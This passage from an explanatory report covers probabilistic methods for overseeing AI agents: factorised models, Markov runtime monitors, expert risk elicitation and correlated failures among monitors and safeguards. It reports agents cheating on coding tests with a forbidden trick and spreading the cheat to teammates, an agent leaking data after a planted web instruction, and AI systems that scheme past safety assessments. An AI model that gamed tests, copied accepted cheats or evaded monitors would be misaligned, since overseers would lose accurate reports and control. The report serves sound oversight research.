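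The refutation also makes no difference to practical calculations. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved the algorithm and calculated the formula size at which its guaranteed running time would beat that of the best older methods. For counting solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables, that size is about 2⁴²⁰ clauses, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

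### Probabilistic circuits

Treewidth describes which outcomes depend on one another, but not how that dependence varies with circumstances. Probabilistic circuits can make use of such variation. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, describes them as networks of three kinds of node. The inputs are simple distributions, usually of one outcome each, product nodes multiply their inputs, and sum nodes take weighted averages. Two conditions make the circuit tractable:

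- Decomposability: the inputs to each product concern different outcomes.
- Smoothness: the inputs to each sum concern the same outcomes.

A circuit that meets both conditions gives any marginal probability in a single pass, in time proportional to its number of connections. To compute the marginal, the overseer sets the input for every outcome they want to ignore to 1. A conditional probability is a ratio of two marginal probabilities, so it takes two passes.

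Suppose 2% of an agent's runs are troubled, and in those runs each of the 40 checkpoints fails independently with probability 25.5%. In the other 98%, each fails independently with probability 0.5%. The circuit has a product for each type of run and a sum that combines the two products with weights 0.02 and 0.98. Each checkpoint's overall chance of failure is 1%. To find the chance that checkpoints 3 and 17 both fail, the overseer sets the inputs for the other 38 checkpoints to 1 and gets 0.02 × 0.255² + 0.98 × 0.005², or about 0.13%, which is 13 times the 0.01% that independence would give.

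Circuits improve most on treewidth-based methods when a system has context-specific independence, meaning that two outcomes are independent in some circumstances but not others. Suppose the agents in the 20 by 20 grid work in one of two modes. In solo mode, each result depends only on the same agent's previous result, and in relay mode, only on the result of the agent to the left. A graph that covers both modes contains the whole grid, so its treewidth is at least 20, but in either mode alone the outcomes form 20 separate chains. A circuit can handle each mode separately and average the two answers, which takes a few thousand steps instead of 840 million.

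A third condition, determinism, requires that for any complete set of results, at most one input to each sum is above zero. Together with decomposability, it lets the overseer find the most probable complete set of results in one pass, a problem that is NP-hard for general networks. The circuit for troubled and normal runs isn't deterministic, because both types of run can produce the same results. It becomes deterministic if the log also records which type of run occurred.

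However, Peharz notes that some distributions with a compact graphical model need an exponentially large circuit. An overseer can instead use a small circuit that approximates the distribution, but its answers will be exact only for the approximation.

The language models inside most AI agents lack these properties. They generate text one token at a time, and each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so the probability of a single output is easy to compute. But the probability that a forbidden command appears anywhere in the output is a sum over an enormous number of possible outputs. Peharz lists computing marginal and conditional probabilities as a challenge for this class of models.

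### Identical copies

Symmetry can make inference feasible even when every outcome depends on every other. Outcomes are exchangeable if swapping any of them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. For copies of the same AI system doing the same kind of task, this means the probability of a pattern of failures depends only on how many copies fail, not which ones.

If the copies are interchangeable, the joint distribution of failures for ten copies needs only 11 probabilities, one for each number of failures from 0 to 10, instead of 1,023. Suppose that no copy fails in 90% of trials, one fails in 8%, and five fail in 2%. A given copy fails with probability 0.08 × 1/10 + 0.02 × 5/10 = 1.8%. Two given copies both fail with probability 0.02 × (5/10) × (4/9), or about 0.44%. If one copy has failed, the chance that a particular other copy has also failed is therefore about 25%.

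*Tractability through Exchangeability* (Niepert and Van den Broeck, 2014) uses this property to explain why some algorithms can compute exact probabilities in densely linked models with millions of variables. It also extends the property to groups of variables. Suppose each of 40 copies has two yes-or-no outcomes, whether it cheated and whether it reported a fault. Each copy then shows one of four patterns, and the overseer only has to count how many copies show each pattern. There are 12,341 possible sets of counts, compared with 2⁸⁰ combinations of outcomes. With three yes-or-no outcomes per copy, there are about 63 million sets of counts, so the method works only when each copy has very few outcomes.

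Exchangeability doesn't hold when the probability of a set of failures depends on which copies fail as well as how many. In Vaid's networks, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated far more often than the rest, so ten cheating agents next to one another are more likely than ten scattered ones. Exchangeability also doesn't hold when copies have different tools, instructions or access rights.

### Influence that fades with distance

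In the chain of checkpoints, a failure at checkpoint 1 raises the chance of failure by 49 percentage points at checkpoint 2, 24 at checkpoint 3, and 12 at checkpoint 4. After ten steps, the effect is less than a tenth of a percentage point. Theorists call this fading of influence correlation decay. When it occurs, an overseer can estimate the probability of one outcome from the part of the system near it and ignore the rest. This can work even if the treewidth is large, but the answers are approximate.

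Theorists have found exactly where this stops working for the earlier example of an agent with many independent faults, where any listed pair causes harm if both faults are present. After a run without harm, the overseer might want to know how likely it is that a particular fault is present but has not yet coincided with the other fault in a listed pair. Physicists use the same mathematics, called the hard-core model, for gas particles that can't occupy neighbouring sites.

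Let λ be the odds of each fault, p/(1 − p), and suppose no fault appears in more than d pairs, where d is at least 3. The threshold is

λ_c = (d − 1)^(d−1) / (d − 2)^d.

In 2006, Dror Weitz found a polynomial-time method that works whenever λ is below this threshold, as Sly recounts in *Computational Transition at the Uniqueness Threshold* (2010). The method approximates the chance of a safe run to any chosen relative error, and ratios of these estimates give the probability of a hidden fault. Sly proved that no polynomial-time method can do the same for every list when λ is just above the threshold, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. *The computational hardness of counting in two-spin models on d-regular graphs* (2012) extended this result to every λ above the threshold.

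If each fault is present in half of all runs, λ is 1. The threshold is 1.05 for d = 5 and 0.76 for d = 6. Approximation is therefore tractable when each fault appears in at most five pairs, but not in general when faults appear in six. With ten pairs per fault, the method works only if each fault's probability is below about 27%.

A tree of faults shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose each fault is paired with one fault above it and two below. Let R be the odds that a fault is present, given that no pair at or below it has caused harm. If the two faults below each have odds R′, then R = λ/(1 + R′)², because the fault can be present only if both of them are absent. With λ = 1, the probabilities from the bottom up are 50%, 20%, 39%, 27%, 35%, 30% and 33%, and they settle at about 32%, so an error at the bottom has almost no effect at the top. With λ = 10, well above the threshold of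 4 for three pairs per fault, the probabilities eventually alternate between 11% and 89%, so the probability at the top depends on whether the number of levels is odd or even, however many there are. Variable elimination can still solve this tree exactly, but it cannot solve a large, heavily looped graph with the same number of pairs per fault.

The change at the threshold is gradual for systems of limited size. Ju, Liu and Yin (2026), in *Fine-Grained Complexity Across the Computational Phase Transition*, studied a standard sampling method that repeatedly picks a fault at random and redraws it given its neighbours. If λ is a small fraction δ above the threshold, the worst-case time for n faults is a polynomial times e^(cnδ²/d), where c is a constant. With 10,000 faults and four pairs per fault (d = 4), nδ²/d is 0.25 at 1% above the threshold and 25 at 10% above it.

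An overseer can't assume that correlations between an AI agent's checkpoints decay. An agent with its whole history in context can react at checkpoint 40 to something it read at checkpoint 1. A hidden fault shared by all the checkpoints also creates dependence that doesn't weaken with distance.

### Links that are never near-certain

Dagum and Luby's 1997 method for networks without extreme probabilities works on graphs of any shape. It is a version of likelihood weighting, which fixes the observed outcomes and simulates only the others, so every run matches the evidence. It then weights each run by the probability the model assigns to the observations in that run.

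If each of those probabilities lies between l and u, and there are k observations, no run can weigh more than (u/l)^k times as much as another. The number of runs needed for a given relative accuracy grows at most in proportion to this ratio. With 20 observations and probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, the ratio is at most about 3,300. With probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, it can reach 10³⁹. The guarantee is therefore useful when there are few observations or the links are weak. It doesn't cover software agents whose permission checks and tests always allow some actions and never allow others.

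### Finding the structure

Sometimes an overseer can get the structure from a system's design, such as a list of which agents can read which files. Otherwise they have to learn it from logs, which can be harder than using it. *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014) reports that finding the best-fitting network of bounded treewidth is NP-hard. For n variables, an exact algorithm takes about 3ⁿ steps, multiplied by a polynomial that depends on the treewidth, compared with about 2ⁿ without the limit. Ignoring polynomial factors, at a billion steps per second and with 40 checkpoints, 2⁴⁰ steps take 18 minutes and 3⁴⁰ take 385 years. For trees, however, C. K. Chow and C. N. Liu showed in 1968 how to find the best fit quickly from the dependence between each pair of outcomes.

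Checking the treewidth of a known graph is easier. The general problem is NP-hard, but *Parameterized Complexity Results for Exact Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (2014) cites an algorithm that decides in linear time whether the treewidth is at most some fixed w. *Total Variation Distance Meets Probabilistic Inference* (2023) uses a simpler method that finds an arrangement of width 4w + 1 if the treewidth is at most w. For w = 3, this allows tables of 16,384 entries instead of 16. An overseer may not need the full graph. *Property testing in graphical models* (2024) considers how to test for a small separation number, a quantity closely related to treewidth.

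Tests on past runs can miss a link that acts only in rare circumstances. An event that never occurs in 100 runs could still have a probability of about 3%. A model that omits such a link will still give exact-looking answers, but they can greatly understate the risk if the link makes safeguards fail together.

| Structure | What it makes feasible | How an overseer could test for it |
|---|---|---|
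| Small treewidth | Exact marginal and conditional probabilities in about n × 2^(w+1) steps | Draw the graph from the design or logs, run a treewidth algorithm, and compare predicted joint failures with new runs |
| Small circuit that is smooth and decomposable | Exact marginal and conditional probabilities in time proportional to the circuit's size; with determinism, also the most probable combination | Fit circuits of increasing size and see whether a small one predicts joint failures in new runs |
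| Exchangeable copies | Exact probabilities from counts, even if every copy depends on every other | Check whether failure rates, and rates of joint failure, are the same for every copy and every pair |
| Correlation decay | Approximate probabilities from each outcome's surroundings | Introduce a fault at one point and measure its effect at increasing distances |
| No near-certain links | Approximate conditional probabilities when there are few observations | Look for rules that always or never allow an action, and for table entries close to 0 or 1 |

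## How is a factorised model of an AI agent built and used?

Overseers can factorise an AI agent's behaviour while it runs or before its release. During a run, a monitor can use a small Markov model to predict whether the agent will cause harm. Before release, analysts can split a possible harm into steps and estimate the chance of each.

A Markov chain is a set of states with a probability for each move between them, where the next state depends only on the current one. The probability of a run is the product P(s₀) ∏ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ). Every step uses the same table of transition probabilities, so a chain with m states needs at most m² entries, however long the run.

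### From logs to a warning

Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, use the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. With made-up counts, an overseer could build a monitor for this rule as follows:

1. Choose the facts that matter for safety, and make each relevant combination a state. Four are enough here: Off (the robot has finished cooking and turned off the stove), Kitchen (stove on, robot present), Away (stove on, robot elsewhere) and Unsafe (the robot has stayed away too long).
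2. Turn the logs into sequences of states, one per minute, and count the moves. Of 200 moves from Kitchen, 100 stayed there, 60 went to Off and 40 to Away. Of 100 moves from Away, 50 stayed there, 40 returned to Kitchen and 10 went to Unsafe.
3. Divide to get probabilities, then compute the chance of ever reaching Unsafe. If this chance is k from Kitchen and a from Away, then k = 0.5k + 0.2a and a = 0.5a + 0.4k + 0.1. The solution is k = 11.8% and a = 29.4%.
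4. Intervene when the predicted risk exceeds a limit.

With a limit of 20%, the monitor acts when the robot leaves the kitchen. With 10%, it acts as soon as the stove is on, so the robot can never cook. With 30%, it does nothing until the robot has broken the rule.

Programs called probabilistic model checkers solve such equations for larger models. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) presents them as an extension of ordinary model checking, which determines whether a model of a system satisfies a rule but gives no probabilities.

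To assign probabilities to harms that never occur in the logs, Wang and Wei use the convention of adding 1 to the count of every move that isn't physically impossible. If the logs held 97 moves from Away and none to Unsafe, adding 1 for each of the three possible destinations would bring the total to 100 and give Unsafe a probability of 1%. Adding 0.1 instead would make it about 0.1%. For rare harms, the result can depend more on the number added than on the data.

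### How well such monitors work

Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard, which they first released as *Pro2Guard* (2025), on simulated household tasks. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. When the predicted risk passed the limit, the monitor either stopped the run or added a warning to the agent's prompt.

| Response | Limit on predicted risk | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
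| No monitor | None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 70% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 30% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 10% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 10% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest stopping rule prevented most unsafe runs, but it also prevented most of the successful ones. Warning the agent instead preserved four fifths of the completed tasks and removed about two thirds of the unsafe runs. Warnings rely on the agent's cooperation, so the result may not carry over to an agent that intends harm.

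The method was also tested in a simulator on Apollo, a self-driving system. With a limit of 70%, the monitor warned before the violation in all seven scenarios and gave no false alarms on safe drives. The warnings came between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds ahead, and three gave less than a second. Since each check takes about 0.1 seconds, the shortest warning would arrive too late to use. Lowering the limit to 30% increased the longest warning to 38.7 seconds but raised the false-alarm rate to 100%.

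Models this small need little computation. A fresh calculation for the household agent took 430 milliseconds, and storing the answer for each state cut this to under 50 milliseconds with 32 states. Data is the tighter constraint. Wang and Wei learned each model from 30 runs. They calculate that guaranteeing an error below ten percentage points with 95% confidence would take 185 to 1,016 runs for driving. The household tasks, for which they used a stronger form of guarantee, would take from 530 to about 100,000. Even then, the guarantee covers only sampling error, so it would not help an overseer detect that they had chosen the wrong states.

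There is less evidence for related systems. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a monitor that updates its model as the agent works, and applies it to RepairAgent, a program that fixes software bugs. The monitor can estimate the chance of a successful fix and the expected number of steps left, which helps to catch an agent that is repeating steps without making progress. The paper reports no accuracy or false-alarm figures, and developers have to define the states by hand.

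Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026) automate that work in *TriCEGAR* with a decision tree that groups situations by the tool the agent is likely to use next. They built a model from 1,000 normal runs of a file-handling agent and tested it on 1,000 runs with planted anomalies. The model detected runs of unusual length and runs with an odd balance of reading and writing, but it raised many false alarms for the second type. A grouping that predicts the next tool well can still put safe and dangerous situations in the same group if the agent uses the same tool in both.

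Some evidence suggests that small models capture much of what agents do. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts compact state machines from agent logs in milliseconds and uses them to predict failures and stop runs early. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026), monitors based on learned Markov models were more accurate and more cautious than monitors that learned without a model.

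### What the Markov assumption discards

In the kitchen model, a robot that left one minute ago and a robot that left nine minutes ago have the same 10% chance of breaking the ten-minute rule in the next minute, although the true chance for the first robot is zero. The model's predictions depend only on the current state, so the overseer has to include any relevant history in that state, for example by replacing Away with a separate state for each minute of absence.

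Hidden intentions are harder to include in the model. Suppose that in 1% of runs an agent has read a malicious instruction on a web page, and half of those runs end in a data leak. If the states record only what the agent is doing, every run in the state "browsing" gets a risk of 0.5%. That figure is calibrated, but it never crosses a 10% limit, even in the runs where the agent has read the instruction. Recording whether the agent has opened an untrusted page would help, but the monitor reads states from the logs, so they can't include an intention that leaves no trace there. Analysts can use models with unobserved states instead, but *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for POMDPs* (2017) describes these as much harder to verify, especially with several components.

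An overseer can also avoid predicting the agent's choices. Koohestani and colleagues use a Markov decision process, which leaves the agent's choice of tool open and assigns probabilities only to the tool's results. The model checker then finds the lowest and highest probability of an outcome over all the ways the agent could choose. If leaving the kitchen is the robot's choice, the risk ranges from 0% if it never leaves to 100% if it goes out again whenever it returns. Koohestani and colleagues compute the lowest chance of failure, which is useful for spotting a task that is going badly whatever the agent does. An overseer who suspects the agent itself needs the highest chance, which may be too high to be informative.

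Some of these problems can be detected in the logs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a program that accepts a Markov chain only if it passes two tests. The chain must correctly predict how long successful runs take, and adding the state before the current one must not improve its predictions enough to justify the larger model. The researchers tried both tests on 15 sets of simulated runs in which the next state depended on the last two. Only the second test rejected any of the sets, and it rejected all 15.

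They also simulated runs based on seven agent frameworks. Chains fitted to half of the runs predicted the share of the other half that would succeed within any given number of steps, with a maximum error of 5.3 percentage points. But they have not yet applied the method to raw logs from standard agent benchmarks, so it is unclear how often real agents would pass. The memory test also checks only one extra step back, so it could miss an agent that reacts to something it read much earlier.

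### Too many states

The model grows quickly as more information is added to the state. Twenty yes-or-no facts allow over a million states, and adding memory multiplies that number. For the rule that a car must move off within ten seconds of a green light, Wang and Wei add a countdown with 103 states, which can make the combined model 103 times as large as the original.

Combining components has the same effect, which computer scientists call state explosion. Ten agents with four states each have 4¹⁰ joint states, or about a million. A separate table for each agent takes far less space, but agents that interact soon become dependent. Exact prediction may then need the joint table, because the treewidth can grow with the number of agents.

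One remedy is to merge states. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) starts with a coarse model that can overstate the danger but not understate it. If the checker finds a route to harm that the real system couldn't take, the method splits the merged states that created that route and checks again. It stops when it has either proved the system safe or found a route to harm that the system could take.

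Compositional verification avoids building the joint model. Suppose one agent backs up files and another deletes those that the first reports as saved, and each has 1,000 states. The joint model has up to a million. The overseer can instead make two smaller checks:

- Whatever the deleting agent does, the backup agent makes a false report in at most 1% of runs.
- Whatever true reports it receives, the deleting agent loses a file in at most 1% of runs.

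Every loss involves either a false report or a mistake made despite true reports, so the chance of losing a file is at most 2%. This holds even if the two kinds of failure are strongly dependent. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to security policies that rely on fallible detectors, such as one that looks for personal data. The method computes an upper bound on the chance of a violation, and this bound holds for any correlation between the detectors.

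The weak point is the phrase "whatever the deleting agent does", because logs show only how the backup agent behaves with partners it has already met. Agents can behave differently with new partners, as GPT-4.1 did in Vaid's experiments when it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Koohestani argues that analysing each agent alone cannot predict behaviour that emerges only when agents interact. Compositional checks can cover such behaviour only if each guarantee holds for every input the other agents could send, including inputs meant to coordinate an attack.

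A run-time monitor also covers only the harms that someone has defined as states. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of validation methods, treats monitoring as a necessary layer that can't replace evidence from other stages, such as simulation before deployment. To decide whether to release a model, a developer needs to estimate the harm across all its uses, including uses by people the developer will never observe.

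### Splitting a harm into steps

Analysts make such estimates with event trees or Bayesian networks. An event tree branches at each step according to whether the step succeeds. A Bayesian network can also include factors that influence several steps. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, researchers led by the nonprofit SaferAI built nine Bayesian networks for different kinds of cyberattack. One models ransomware attacks on small firms, in which criminals steal files, encrypt the originals and demand payment. It calculates yearly harm by multiplying the number of criminal groups, the number of attacks per group, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage per successful attack.

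The researchers took the steps of the attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They estimated the chance of each step without AI help, given success at the step before:

| Step | Most likely value | 5–95% range | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in | 60% | 25–90% | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% | 30% |
| Gain higher privileges | 70% | 25–90% | 21% |
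| Explore the network | 85% | 70–95% | 18% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% | 12% |
| Collect files | 90% | 75–95% | 10% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | 80–100% | 9% |
| Copy the files out | 85% | 70–90% | 8% |
| Encrypt the originals | 80% | 60–90% | 6.4% |

An attack succeeds only if every step does, so the model needs no probabilities for what happens after a failure. This reduces the number of probabilities from the 511 in a full joint distribution to nine, but the model can then give only the probability that the whole attack succeeds.

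With ten groups, 200 attacks each and $0.8 million of damage per successful attack, the estimated damage is $102 million a year. As a check, the researchers calculated that if all similar criminals earned as much, ransom payments worldwide would be about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million.

### Asking experts about AI

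To add AI to the model, the researchers linked each uncertain quantity to either Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, or BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. They chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, they asked what the linked quantities would be if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to that task's difficulty.

Nine of 43 invited cybersecurity experts agreed to take part. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop and answered again. The ransomware model alone required 50 such estimates from each expert, and the whole process takes weeks or months.

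The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Some gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as one would hope, but others barely did, and the correlation between range width and distance from the average ran from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert gave a value three times lower than the figure without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure, and another gave the same answer at all five levels of difficulty.

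For the other eight models, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to simulate five different experts. On the ransomware model, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger, in places by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts were also sometimes incoherent, giving a lower risk for an AI that could solve harder tasks as well as all the easier ones than for one that could solve only the easier ones.

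Based on the simulated experts' answers, the most likely harm from ransomware against small firms is $103 million a year when attackers use the best AI of October 2025, with a 5–95% range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier $102 million, because it is the peak of a simulated distribution with a long upper tail, whereas the $102 million came from multiplying the most likely values. The researchers compared averages instead, and found that AI raised expected harm in seven of the nine models.

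### Are the numbers worth having?

The main argument for these models is that they make assumptions explicit. Someone who thinks $102 million is too high can point to the step they dispute, lower its probability from 50% to 30%, and see the total fall by two fifths. The models also help show where AI assistance would matter most. If nothing else changed, an AI that made running malicious code certain to succeed would double the harm, while one that made exploring the network certain to succeed would increase it by only 18%. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) adds that a shared model gives evaluators a framework for designing tests. It also notes that the US nuclear regulator uses expert estimates where records are lacking.

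Critics can object that the output looks more precise than the inputs allow. The model's average ransom of $550,000 rests partly on the assumption that the ratio of mean to median payment hadn't changed since the year before, while the security company CrowdStrike reported an average of $2.73 million. The researchers reply that the numbers are a starting point for criticism, and advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Publishing ranges also helps, but a range whose top is 200 times its bottom is too wide to determine whether the risk is below a limit such as $100 million a year. For now, the models are better suited to comparing steps and locating disagreements than to approving a release.

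A second weakness is that the models omit some attacks and safeguards. The ransomware model includes only one way in, through a vulnerable public application, and none of the nine models covers attacks that nobody has thought of. These omissions make the total too low. But the model also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't respond with AI of their own, which pushes the total up. Analysts can add paths and safeguards as they learn about them, but until then they can't tell whether the total is too high or too low.

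The error in the overall estimate also depends on whether the errors in different steps are correlated. If the true value of every step in the table were at the bottom of its range, 0.1% of attacks would succeed, compared with 43% if every value were at the top. Independent errors would partly cancel, but errors with a common source, such as reports from security companies that overstate the threat, would not. The researchers account for some of this correlation by taking all the values in each simulated draw from the same expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about one step can be pessimistic about the rest. This method doesn't capture mistakes that all the experts share.

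## What happens when failures assumed independent are not?

Multiplying failure rates as though the failures were independent can make a set of safeguards look many times safer than it is. Suppose three monitors check every action an AI agent takes, each misses 10% of the bad ones, and a bad action gets through only if all three miss it. If the misses are independent, 0.1³, or 0.1%, of bad actions get through.

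Now suppose a fifth of each monitor's misses come from a cause that affects all three, such as a file format that none of them can read. The overseer can work out the new figure in three steps:

1. A fifth of 10% is 2%, so the shared cause is present in 2% of bad actions, and all three monitors miss those.
2. Each monitor misses some of the other 98% too, at a rate q that brings its total to 10%. Solving 0.02 + 0.98q = 0.10 gives q = 8.2%.
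3. The chance that all three miss is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³, or about 2%, which is twenty times the independent figure.

Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, and they call the shared fraction of failures the beta factor. As with Dung and Mai's ten safeguards, testing each monitor alone would not reveal the shared weakness, and extra monitors barely help. A fourth monitor with the same weakness lowers the joint miss rate from 2.05% to 2.00%, whereas it would cut the rate tenfold if failures were independent. Even a beta factor of 1% would double the joint miss rate expected under independence, to about 0.2%.

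### Separately written programs

The classic test of independence comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could not discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases.

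The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed in 0.07% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 that independence predicts. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, to check whether three points lie on a straight line, some students tested whether the angle between them was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. The common faults appeared in programs from both universities, so a shared education doesn't explain the overlap.

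Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing removes unusual faults sooner than those caused by common misconceptions. If testing works that way, the beta factor rises as developers debug their monitors, because a growing proportion of the remaining misses are shared. Knight and Leveson stressed that their result came from one small program and might not extend to others.

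If some bad actions are harder to catch than others, monitors' failures are dependent even when no two monitors share a fault. Suppose each of three monitors misses 2% of the bad actions in an easy half and 18% in a hard half, independently within each half. Each monitor misses 10% overall, but all three miss (0.02³ + 0.18³)/2, or 0.29%, of bad actions, compared with 0.1% if their failures were independent. For any two of these monitors, the joint miss rate equals the rate under independence plus the variance of the miss rate across actions, so their failures are independent only if every bad action is equally hard to catch.

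*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the missile experiment with AI agents in place of the students. It combined five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. In a million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different languages often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

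Majority voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and found an average of 131 failures per million cases, down from 387 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the average would have been about 0.3. Two thirds of the groups never failed, and the rest failed 416 times on average. Voting removed nearly all of the worst program's 10,469 failures, because few other programs shared them, but it had no effect on a mistake that two of the three programs shared.

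Other programming tasks show a similar shortfall. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs by 12 language models on 224 contest problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. Groups of programs from a single model achieved less than 30% of the expected gain. Asking the models for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, so an overseer who uses ordinary cases to measure the dependence between failures may underestimate it for unusual ones.

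### Language models that make the same mistakes

Most monitors are language models, and there is direct evidence that language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same developer shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different developers.

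These percentages show which wrong answers two models give when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong. A monitor that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" has only one possible wrong answer in each case, so an overseer needs to know how often it is wrong on the same cases as the other monitors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy:

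similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of questions and are both wrong on 1%. If they instead agree on 91%, they are both wrong on 5.5%, and their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full similarity measure also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer.

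Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, since more accurate models also resemble good judges more closely, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after adjusting for it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from a small model in its own family as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on the same questions in multiple-choice form. Kim and colleagues explain that shared errors produce such bias because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. A monitor can approve an agent's mistake for the same reason.

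In a comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose. This matters for oversight because people will rely on AI monitors most when models are too capable for people to check. But both studies used models older than the current generation and mostly multiple-choice tests. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite on programming problems, where stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. An overseer therefore has to measure the overlap in mistakes for the particular monitors and task, and can't infer it from how capable the models are.

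### Failures that spread

Agents that can see one another's work can also spread failures. Vaid studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using the programming problems that agents could pass only by using a forbidden trick. In teams that shared a record of their members' code, 94% of agents that saw an accepted solution that used the trick also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

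Suppose two agents work in turn at these rates, and the second sees what the first submitted. The first cheats with probability 4%. The second cheats with probability 94% if the first cheated and 4% if it did not. The probability that both cheat is 0.04 × 0.94, or 3.8%, compared with 0.16% if they were independent. The second agent's overall probability of cheating rises from 4% to 0.04 × 0.94 + 0.96 × 0.04, or 7.6%. Testing agents alone and assuming independence would therefore underestimate both probabilities.

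Vaid also planted one cheater in each of the 256-agent networks described earlier, and the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12% were cheating by the last of those rounds.

A common cause could also start the cheating. In one experiment, a third of agents cheated in the first round, before any had seen a teammate's work. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions that said code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases with that sentence, and agents in teams cheated in 4 of 68 without it. Every agent given the same instructions has the same weakness, even if they never communicate.

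Cheating spread even though an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it cheated. Vaid proposes testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

These rates may be unusually high, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem. But agents who had seen an accepted cheat and then got a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents who hadn't seen one.

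### How correct findings produce an overconfident verdict

Shared errors also affect the evidence that developers use to decide whether a model is safe to release. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next AI is safe. This research produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new AI isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). The paper argues that this estimate can be badly wrong even if every study behind it is correct to within its stated uncertainty.

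One example is a set of ten papers, each giving evidence that a new AI isn't scheming. Treated as independent, the papers make scheming look very unlikely. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, they may all be misleading together, and the true risk is much higher.

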